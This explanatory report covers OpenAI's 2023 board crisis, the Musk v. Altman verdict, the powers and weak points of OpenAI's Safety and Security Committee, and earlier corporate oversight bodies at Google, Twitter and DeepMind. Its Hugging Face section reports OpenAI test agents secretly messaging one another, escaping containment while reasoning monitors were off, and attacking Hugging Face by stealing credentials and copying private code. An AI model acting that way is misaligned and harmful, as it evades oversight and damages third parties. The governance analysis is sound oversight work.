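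WilmerHale also found that the directors had not acted because of concerns about OpenAI's finances, how fast it was developing AI, what it had told investors, customers and partners, or the safety and security of its products. The last point can be reconciled with Toner's testimony that Altman had withheld information about safety risks. She told the jury that there was "no one single cause," only a pattern in his honesty and in his resistance to oversight. On that view, the directors thought they would not find out if a product was dangerous, but did not think that any particular product was.

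McCauley's testimony supports this reading. According to Piedmont Exedra, she listed complaints from senior leaders and Altman's lies and resistance to oversight among the board's concerns, and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." The nonprofit's control depended on management keeping the board informed. She and others were increasingly unsure whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the business, while she expected the stakes for safety to rise.

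Altman told the jury there had been a "breakdown of trust" and "a big difference of opinion." He denied trying to deceive the directors and said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings." His account is close to WilmerHale's but differs from Toner's and McCauley's on whether he caused the breakdown by being dishonest.

The review has a structural weakness because Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he should have stayed out would have cast doubt on that settlement. This does not show that they influenced the lawyers. Sutskever, whom WilmerHale interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence, though he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it. Publishing the report without the confidential testimony would have let others check the review.

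After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and returned Altman to his seat. It also adopted new governance guidelines, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline, and created more committees, including one on mission and strategy. Most of these are ordinary good practice. The hotline came closest to addressing the old board's problem, because it let employees report concerns without going through the chief executive.

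### Did the new board supervise Altman less?

Of the three directors who joined in March 2024, Desmond-Hellmann had led the Gates Foundation, Seligman had been Sony's general counsel, and Simo was chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI emphasized their experience in leadership, regulation and governance, which Sutskever said the old board had lacked. OpenAI did not claim that they had expertise in AI safety.

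Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the replacements did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the directors who had left. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, but the backgrounds that OpenAI published support her concern for the period up to March 2024. The gap later narrowed as the board set up a safety committee in May 2024 and added Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, in August. Kolter told the jury that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety.

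Taylor's view of Altman is nearly the opposite of his predecessors'. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Taylor testified Altman had "been forthright with me and the other board members" and had exceeded his expectations. As an example, Taylor said Altman had stepped aside from approving a 2024 deal with Reddit, in which Altman holds a stake.

The old directors may have misjudged Altman, he may have become more open after nearly losing his job, or the new directors may ask fewer difficult questions. Taylor's testimony fits all three explanations, and it is praise from a chairman who helped to reinstate Altman, so it cannot decide between them alone. Messages or minutes showing what Altman told each board, and when, would help.

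The new directors had the same formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they knew what had happened when their predecessors used it. Any director considering a second attempt would have to expect another staff revolt, and Altman would know this too. The board could be weaker for that reason even if every new member were independent and well informed. It could reduce the problem by preparing written findings, finding a successor whom the staff respected, and reaching an understanding with Microsoft before the vote.

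OpenAI's executives could argue that the same experience has a benefit. A board that expects resistance has good reason to investigate properly and hear the chief executive's side before it acts, and WilmerHale found that the old directors had done neither. But a staff revolt would hurt a board whether its dismissal decision was well founded or careless, and in November 2023 most employees had no way to tell which it was.

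### What the verdict decided

On May 18, 2026, a jury of nine in Oakland, California, deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding.

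Musk had accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. FindLaw explains that he had three years to sue over the first claim and two over the second. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form and did not consider whether the accusations were true. The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach also failed.

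The verdict therefore vindicates neither Altman nor the directors who dismissed him. The cutoff dates for the claims ran from August 2021 to August 2022, according to The American Bazaar, more than a year before the dismissal. The jury made no finding on whether Altman had misled the board, whether the directors were right to remove him, or whether Microsoft had too much say over their successors. Witnesses testified on these points publicly and under oath, but neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whom to believe.

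Musk had also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, which the board had failed to do by vote. After the verdict, he said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). He would first have to overturn the ruling on timing. Even a new trial would be about OpenAI's charitable purpose and the money its leaders made, with the events of November 2023 as background evidence.

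## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's new board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, six months after the crisis that removed most of the old board. At first the committee could only give advice, and Altman was a member. He left it in September 2024. By September 2026 the committee could halt the release of a model, and its newest member, Paul Christiano, was an open critic of the industry's safety efforts. These membership changes made the committee more independent of management, but the agreements that now protect its powers do much less to protect its members' seats.

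### From giving advice to halting releases

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on May 28, 2024, and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes and send recommendations to the full board. Bret Taylor chaired it, and Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman were the other directors. Five senior employees also sat on it, among them the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of security, Matt Knight. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June, bringing the committee to ten members, six of whom worked for OpenAI.

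OpenAI announced the committee less than ten days after dissolving its Superalignment team, which had studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, according to Fortune (2024). In *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, Morris (2024) calls that team the company's original safety committee. But the team was a research group, so its dissolution is weak evidence that OpenAI replaced one oversight body with a more compliant one.

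The larger change came on September 16, 2024, after the 90-day review. Altman, Taylor and the five employees left the committee. Zico Kolter became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, but said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board." That wording left unclear whether the four directors could delay a release that the rest of the board wanted.

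The board had set out the committee's mandate a day earlier in a unanimous written consent, so Altman must have agreed to it. OpenAI has not published the consent. Morris thought Altman had left the committee because of worries about conflicts of interest.

| Date | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman, Altman, five employees; Nakasone from June | Recommendations to the full board |
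| September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | Can delay releases, "along with the full board" |
| October 2025 | The same four | Can halt releases, under agreements with two attorneys general |
| September 2026 | The same four and Paul Christiano | No announced change |

The committee therefore appears to have five members today: Christiano and the four directors named in 2024. This count would be wrong if one of those four directors had left without an announcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, confirms that Christiano was still a member in mid-November.

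None of the five works for OpenAI. Four of them are co-opted directors, having joined the board under Altman. The exception is D'Angelo.

### What California and Delaware secured

OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object. The committee's authority was a large part of what OpenAI agreed to in return. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. Until then, however, a majority of the board could have revoked that authority at any meeting without telling anyone outside the company.

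Under paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI Group's directors and the members of the Safety and Security Committee may consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide questions of safety or security, not what a decision would cost stockholders.

Paragraph 9 keeps the committee within the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. It also provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send the attorney general this contract and any material amendment "promptly," so the attorney general could receive an amendment after it takes effect.

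Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the Group's board. The chair may attend all meetings of that board and its committees, and receives the information that the Group's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety and security. These rights give the chair strong protection against a board that withholds information, but they are of little use if management withholds it from the whole board, which is what Toner and McCauley complained of in 2023.

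Paragraph 11 lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems," even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It gives this power to the committee without mentioning the full board, which resolves the question left open in 2024. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but the paragraph does not specify how many days before.

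Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the Group, a change to the Group's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Foundation's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Changes to the committee are not on that list.

The parties can end the memorandum only by agreeing in writing, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The notice requirement gives the attorney general time to object, negotiate or go to court, but it does not let the office refuse a change.

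Delaware obtained similar commitments. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the committee stays in the nonprofit and keeps its power to halt releases, and its chair does not sit on the Group's board. The state is also to receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance," a phrase that has no equivalent in California's text.

### Which routes remain open

Dissolving the committee would now be difficult. The memorandum provides that the SSC "will be a committee" of the nonprofit, so abolishing it outright would break an agreement with California. However, paragraph 8 allows for a "successor committee," which suggests OpenAI could rename or rebuild the SSC. OpenAI would still have to give notice if the successor had weaker powers.

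The easiest way to neutralize the committee is to change its members. Neither state's text names anyone who must stay on the committee or limits the reasons for removing a member. The texts also do not clearly protect Kolter's position as chair. California's makes him chair "when the Recapitalization is consummated," and Delaware's describes him as the initial chair. Any later chair must, like him, have no seat on the Group's board, but the Foundation could meet that condition by appointing a new director of its choice and making that person chair.

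The Foundation directors who are not on the Safety and Security Committee probably have enough votes to replace all its members. OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors in June 2026, then appointed two more in July and Christiano in September. If nobody has left, the board has eleven directors, of whom five are on the committee and six are not. Under ordinary majority rules, those six could outvote the committee at a full meeting. All six, including Altman, also sit on the Group's board. There is no sign that any of them has considered replacing the committee.

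Under California's text, either attorney general would probably not have to be told before a committee member was replaced. Paragraph 11 requires notice only of changes to the committee's authority, and replacing a member doesn't change that authority. A lawyer for the state could argue that replacing every independent-minded member changes the authority in substance, but that is a very broad reading of "authority".

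Delaware's phrase seems more promising at first. The state calls the committee "a critical decision maker," so replacing most of its members at once would be a significant change in corporate governance on any ordinary reading. Replacing one member out of five probably would not be, since directors often move between committees.

The phrase "significant changes in corporate governance" comes from a press release, and the underlying agreement may be narrower. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, examines both states' agreements clause by clause. According to the report, Delaware's notice clause covers a change of control, a change of mission and a reduction in the special shares' rights, much like California's paragraph 19. If the press office was only summarizing that list, the phrase does not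 cover the committee's members. Delaware could settle the point by stating its interpretation.

The committee could also be allowed to lapse, because neither text sets a minimum number of members, a schedule of meetings or a deadline for filling an empty seat. The effect would depend on whether a release can go ahead without the committee's decision, and the memorandum is unclear on this. The phrase "approval right" suggests that a release would wait, but the power to "require mitigation measures" suggests that it would go ahead. The contract between the Foundation and the Group should settle this, but OpenAI has not published it.

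Neither agreement prevents the members from resigning together or requires them to tell the attorneys general why. If they did, the Foundation's board would choose their successors.

### Christiano and the second independent seat

Both states required OpenAI to reduce the overlap between the Foundation's and the Group's boards within a year, but in different words. Delaware asked for at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the Group's board. California asked, in paragraph 14 of its memorandum, that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director," in addition to the chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board.

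The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. He joined the Foundation's board and the SSC, and became a non-voting observer on the Group's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards as a director, which the Foundation's announcement contradicts. Serving as a director on the Group's board would have disqualified him under both agreements.

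With Kolter and Christiano, the Foundation has the two directors that Delaware asked for. Whether Christiano meets California's condition depends on the meaning of "current." He qualifies if it means a director in office at the deadline, but not if it means one in office when the parties signed in October 2025. Under the second reading, one of the directors serving on both boards at the signing had to give up the Group seat.

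OpenAI's description favors the stricter reading. The company promised that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which only someone who had served on both boards could do. The same page refers to "all current OpenAI Foundation directors," which plainly means those in office at the time.

The purpose of the clause supports Christiano's appointment. The clause was meant to give the nonprofit a second director who owes nothing to the business, and someone who has never sat on the Group's board serves that purpose at least as well as someone who has just left it. Even OpenAI's critics seem to have read it this way. Not For Private Gain, written shortly before his appointment, urged OpenAI to name a second director for the nonprofit alone, without insisting on an existing director.

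California will probably accept the looser reading if the question comes up. The OpenAI Foundation linked the appointment to the 2025 governance commitments but did not state that it fulfilled this one. On October 1, the Foundation's front page listed no other board change among its recent news. Neither agreement expressly states how long the second director must stay off the Group's board after the year ends.

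A footnote to the announcement states that Christiano, "as a Senior Technical Advisor," will recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations." This recusal applies to his government work. Senior Technical Advisor is his job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests advanced models, and the announcement describes that job in the present tense. He will not deal with OpenAI or evaluate any company's models for the government, but he remains free to do both on the SSC.

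The recusal deprives the government of one of its best-qualified evaluators for as long as he holds both positions. The arrangement is also still somewhat awkward, because he helps oversee OpenAI while working for an agency that tests its models.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so he is not a complete outsider, but he is not a reliable ally of management either. In his statement on joining, he wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the public should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years.

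By November he was more worried. In a podcast interview that Constantin describes, he said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also argued that developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security was too weak to prevent theft and would take months to fix. He was speaking as a private citizen and did not claim that the board agreed with him.

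Christiano went further than the paper that got Helen Toner into trouble in 2023, because he called for the whole industry, including OpenAI, to stop some of its most valuable work. He was still on the board and the committee when Constantin wrote, a day after the interview came out. A day is far too short to show that OpenAI has become more tolerant of critical directors, but whether he keeps his seat is now worth watching.

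### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026. Six months earlier, he had refused to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release. Under oath, he said it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models," according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that in many other cases its requests for more information had delayed a model in practice, and that the company had not pushed back.

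This testimony counts against the view that the committee exists only on paper. Formal delays hurt a company whose competitors release new models every few weeks, and a committee with no real power would be unlikely to ask for one. Not For Private Gain, which is otherwise critical of OpenAI, found the testimony encouraging and judged OpenAI compliant on this point.

In court, Kolter did not identify the delayed models, explain the committee's concerns or say whether the delays lasted days or months. The absence of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for things management was willing to give. Kolter said the committee had "requested" delays, although the memorandum lets it require them. There is no public record of the committee refusing when management wanted to go ahead, which would be the real test of its veto.

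### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The warning signs went back more than two months. Not For Private Gain pieces the events together from OpenAI's technical report and other published accounts:

- From May 12, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed this in May but did not understand its significance.
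- On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required."
- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing their hacking abilities on July 7.
- The agents then got back onto the internet and spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face, taking more than 17,000 separate actions. They stole credentials and copied private code.
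- Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16. Only then did OpenAI realize that its models were responsible.

About 1,200 agents had used the unsanctioned channel, and around 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes how the agents cooperated before the attack and reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action.

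There is no public record of what the SSC knew during those two months. If managers told the committee about the message board or the crashed server and it let the tests continue, it misjudged the danger. If nobody told it, the problem was its access to information. A more innocent possibility is that the managers who brief the committee did not understand what was happening and so had nothing to report. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing the investigation. That is an appropriate job for it, but the investigation may have to examine the committee's own role.

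The incident also fell outside the power people usually attribute to the committee, a veto over releases. The veto applies when a finished model is about to go to customers, and these models did their damage while still in testing. The committee's mandate is broader than the veto because paragraph 9 covers safety practices in "model development and deployment." The committee could probably have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests or turn on the monitors. But it would first have needed to know about the tests, and a committee that meets to review launches may not hear about a test that engineers consider routine.

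The release of OpenAI's next major model, Astra, put the committee in a difficult position soon afterwards. OpenAI had found that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. The company paused some of Astra's training and testing. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had intended to write safeguards for that level before any model reached it, but had not done so. In August, OpenAI announced that it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework.

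OpenAI released Astra in early September, the week before Christiano's appointment. The committee has the final say on such releases, according to TechCrunch's report, which appeared in Ukrainian as Сизов's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), so it presumably approved the model or chose not to object. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee privately insisted on strict conditions or approved the model with little scrutiny.

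### The people the committee depends on

The SSC's members have other jobs, and they learn about models mostly from the company they oversee. Under the September 2024 arrangement, OpenAI's leadership briefs the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and its members also meet the safety and security teams. A separate staff body, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, according to an update on OpenAI's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). Much of the evidence therefore passes through management before it reaches the committee.

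Departures among the safety staff therefore matter to the committee, even though none of them changes its membership. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 after what he called a long disagreement with the company's leaders about its priorities. He accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favor of "shiny products."

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July 2026, and Saachi Jain took over his job temporarily. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that his departure followed a reorganization that put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety teams under a research executive. News of Heidecke's exit came days before the Hugging Face attack became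 public, but no evidence connects the two.

This kind of reorganization may help safety researchers catch problems sooner, because they work alongside the people training a model. OpenAI said it wanted closer collaboration when it regrouped its research, safety and policy teams in 2024. But the executive responsible for safety now also answers for research progress, so the committee has one fewer senior person to ask for an independent opinion.

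In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside organization that examined the incident. The three sent an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC and two other bodies. In it they deny leaking to the press and say they followed the company's rules at the time in their dealings with outside organizations. Wang acknowledges accidentally opening an executive's sensitive email through access she had asked the IT department to remove.

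The letter gives only the fired employees' side, and they do not claim that OpenAI fired them for raising safety concerns. They worry mainly that the dismissals have frightened their remaining colleagues. This would matter to the committee even if OpenAI had good grounds in all three cases, because an engineer who is unsure what counts as a firing offense may decide not to tell a director about a strange message board.

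The committee could hire people of its own. Paragraph 13 of California's memorandum requires the Group to provide the nonprofit, free of charge, with the staff, technology and other resources that it reasonably needs. On paper this is one of the most useful clauses in the agreement, although if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's full board decides, not the committee.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the Group, although it has hired people to give away money. It also quotes Taylor's testimony that the Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety," while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization." Taylor was answering a question about safety research, and he was right that the nonprofit does none. But the description was odd because he chairs the nonprofit, and its committee can stop the Group's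 releases.

The report's signatories include Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, whom OpenAI subpoenaed at his home while preparing its defense against Musk. Calvin has reason to be suspicious of the company, but in 2025 he told O'Brien that Kolter seemed a good choice and that he was "cautiously optimistic" if the committee could hire staff. A year later there is no visible hiring, which is disappointing by that standard.

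Outside researchers could also keep the committee informed. In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations for a pilot program: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Critics told NPR that the program fell well short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list.

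OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Even limited access is more than most companies offer. But the early signs of something like the Hugging Face incident would probably appear in internal messages.

### Shared directors and a stock market listing

Three of the SSC's five members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, also sit on the Group's board. They are enough for a quorum and a majority, so directors of the business can decide any question before the committee. OpenAI says the overlap between the boards avoids "fragmented governance" and makes the mission and commercial success advance together. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, calls the result the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry."

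This argument has some merit. Directors who sit on both boards know the business well, and a committee of complete outsiders might not learn about a risky project until it was finished. Paragraph 8 also forbids these directors to consider profits in safety decisions, whichever board they are acting for.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) objects that even honest and careful directors would struggle to keep two sets of duties apart. It also points to a financial incentive. The Foundation owns about a quarter of the Group and will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A Foundation committee therefore decides whether to delay products whose success would make the Foundation richer. The law can require directors to disregard that money, but nobody can check whether they do.

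According to the same statement, the Group's shareholders can also remove its directors, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months. Removal takes a two-thirds vote. Given the shareholdings of October 2025, if the Foundation had been opposed, that would have required about 90 percent of all the other shares. Such a vote could not remove anyone from the SSC, because its members hold their seats through the Foundation. But it could remove three of them from the Group's board, which gives those three a mild reason to keep shareholders content.

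OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the memorandum, and issuing new shares that carry a vote on the Group's directors would generally need the Foundation's written approval. But new investors would want to know how often a five-member committee can hold up a product, and OpenAI might come under pressure to narrow the contract that gives the committee this power. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

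That confirmation would fit most naturally in the annual public report on the mission, which paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires from the Group. The first report was due around the end of October 2026 and had not appeared when Not For Private Gain wrote in September. Paragraph 17 requires only that the reports "demonstrate its progress toward its mission," so OpenAI could comply without mentioning the committee. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to disclose when the SSC has delayed a model, what staff the SSC has, and what it was told before the Hugging Face attack. It also asks for the written consent of September 2024, which the attorneys general relied on and the public has never seen.

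## Dissolving an oversight body or letting it lapse

OpenAI would have to break an agreement with California to abolish its safety committee. In 2019, Google ended its AI advisory council with a short note on its website, nine days after announcing the council. Only the announcement had established the council, so Google had no contract to break or bylaw to change. Other oversight bodies stop working without any announcement, when their members' terms expire and nobody replaces them.

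### Google's council of 2019

Google wanted outside opinions on difficult questions under its AI Principles, the ethical charter it had adopted in June 2018. On March 26, 2019, its head of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) named eight members and gave facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples of topics they would consider. They would meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. Walker also wanted to "see what agenda they want to set" (Pujari, 2019).

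The closest thing the council had to a charter was one paragraph that Google (2019) placed above the members' biographies. In it, Google promised "robust discussion" but did not mention any powers, a term of office beyond 2019 or a procedure for ending the council. The members were unpaid, according to Futurism.

The outside council would have added opinions to Google's review process, but the power to stop a product stayed with Google's own staff. In late 2018 Google described three internal groups that reviewed projects against its AI principles: a responsible innovation team that made first assessments, a group of senior experts, and a council of senior executives for the hardest cases. These groups had carried out more than 100 reviews, and Google had decided to hold off on offering a general-purpose facial recognition service.

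Two of the members drew objections almost at once. Dyan Gibbens ran Trumbull, which develops autonomous systems for the defense industry. Thousands of Google employees had protested the year before against Google's work analyzing drone video for the Pentagon, and her appointment revived that dispute. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Employees accused her of hostility to transgender people and immigrants, and started a petition to remove her.

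On March 30 Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, announced that he would not take up his seat, saying the council was not "the right forum" for him to work on fairness and inclusion. By the evening of April 1, 855 Google employees and 143 other people had signed the protest letter, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* reported that the number of employee signatories later passed 2,400. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, another member, publicly called James's appointment a mistake and said he had advised Google to remove her.

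On April 4 Google told the news site Vox that it was closing the council (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). "It's become clear that in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted," the company said. It said it was "going back to the drawing board" and would find other ways of getting outside opinions. Google did not mention James, Gibbens or the petition in its statement.

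### Why end the whole council?

The employees had asked Google to remove one member, which would have left six, enough for a useful discussion. But removing her would have angered conservatives at an awkward time. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met President Trump around the time of the announcement, and Trump wrote afterwards that they had discussed "political fairness." MIT Technology Review suggested that Google may have chosen James and Gibbens partly to appease its critics on the right.

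Joanna Bryson, a council member and AI researcher at the University of Bath, gave some support to this reading. Tech.co's *Google Disbands AI Committee Before First Meeting* reports that she had asked Google about its links with the right. She said the company told her it needed diversity to be convincing to society broadly, including the Republican Party. If Google had invited James for that reason, removing her would have defeated the purpose. Keeping her meant a longer fight with its own staff and perhaps more resignations, since the other members were "swamped" with demands to explain why they stayed, according to Common Dreams (2019). Google avoided the choice by closing the council, and lost almost nothing by doing so.

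Google closed the council before its members had met or criticized a product, and nobody has shown that it wanted to escape their scrutiny. But the closure did cancel some planned work. *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019) reports that the first meeting would have included a full day of "stress testing" a draft policy on face recognition, which was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from the members. The employees Bryson spoke to seemed deeply disturbed by what the technology could do, and she assumed that Google kept the policy without the council's test.

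Bryson thought the council would have worked. In her view, Google had deliberately picked outspoken people who disagreed with one another but would listen. She stressed that it was an advisory council on technology, not an ethics board, and that nobody had intended it to control Google. She blamed the company for how it ended, telling Forbes that Google had "pulled the plug rather than defend themselves," a remark Business Insider repeated.

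James was angrier, and wrote in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (2019) that the company had "given in to the mentality of a rage mob." She had expected the other members to question her about her views, and regretted that they would never have the chance. So two members with very different politics wanted the council to go ahead.

Outside critics doubted that the council had been worth saving. Ben Wagner, an AI researcher in Vienna, called such initiatives "ethics-washing," a superficial effort that helps a company avoid regulation. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left an AI company over its work for the Pentagon, told O'Brien and Lerman that companies seemed to set up boards without authority "for the press of it all." Their criticism fits the council's lack of powers, but it fits less well with the full day set aside for an unfinished policy, since a company that only wanted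 publicity could have shown the members a policy it had already settled.

### What Google put in its place

Google still seeks outside opinions, but mostly by having other organizations test its models. It gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3, which launched in November 2025, and obtained assessments from Apollo Research and other independent evaluators, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). These testers examine a model in detail, which ATEAC could hardly have done in four meetings a year, but they do not discuss whether Google should have a product at all, as ATEAC might have.

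The bodies that make or shape decisions consist of insiders. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, approves model releases. An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members makes recommendations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. The report lists no council of outsiders among these forums.

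Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes two more internal councils, a Responsibility and Safety Council that two DeepMind executives chaired in early 2026 and an AGI Safety Council under co-founder Shane Legg. Alphabet's board added a Risk & Compliance Committee in October 2025, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026). The launch forum has more power than ATEAC did because it can withhold approval, but its members are easier to influence because Google employs them.

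Google has also moved its internal reviewers several times. In January 2024 the responsible innovation team lost its leader, and 90 percent of its members moved to the trust and safety department, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that a spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. Three months later Google moved other responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* explained that these teams should be closer to where the company builds its models.

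In August 2026, news broke that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they were worried about access. The employees' concern is reasonable because the team's new managers also have to defend Google's products to governments, although leaving DeepMind could in principle make the team more independent of the people building the models.

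### Twitter's Trust and Safety Council

Twitter's council, set up in 2016, was larger than Google's and lasted much longer. By 2022 it consisted of about 100 civil rights groups, researchers and other outsiders who advised on harassment, child exploitation and suicide. It was not an AI body and did not decide what to do about individual posts. Like Google's council, it had weak standing because it could continue only as long as the company wanted it.

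Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On December 8, three members of the company's Trust and Safety Council resigned, saying users' safety was declining under his ownership. The remaining members were due to meet Twitter's managers by video on December 12. Less than an hour before the meeting, the company dissolved the council by email, the Associated Press reported. Twitter wrote that it was reconsidering how to get outside advice and had decided that the council was "not the best structure" for it.

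This case looks more like a company escaping its critics than Google's does. Some members had publicly attacked the company four days earlier, and the others were about to question its managers. But Musk had also dismissed Twitter's top executives, cut about half of the staff and become its only director, so he might well have ended the council even if nobody had resigned. The timing of the email suggests haste or indifference at least as much as a plan to silence anyone.

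On October 28, the day after he bought Twitter, Musk had announced a different body, a content moderation council with "widely diverse viewpoints", and said Twitter would make no major decisions about content or reinstating accounts until it met. He began reinstating prominent accounts in November without the council. A company can therefore avoid oversight by never appointing the members of a body it has promised.

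### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in January 2014. DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, according to TIME. Google also agreed to an ethics board.

This board may have had more formal power than any of the advisory councils. The journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843* magazine in 2019 that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale, and that the agreement gave the ethics board control over any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. If his account is right, Google had accepted a limit on its ownership of what could become DeepMind's most valuable product.

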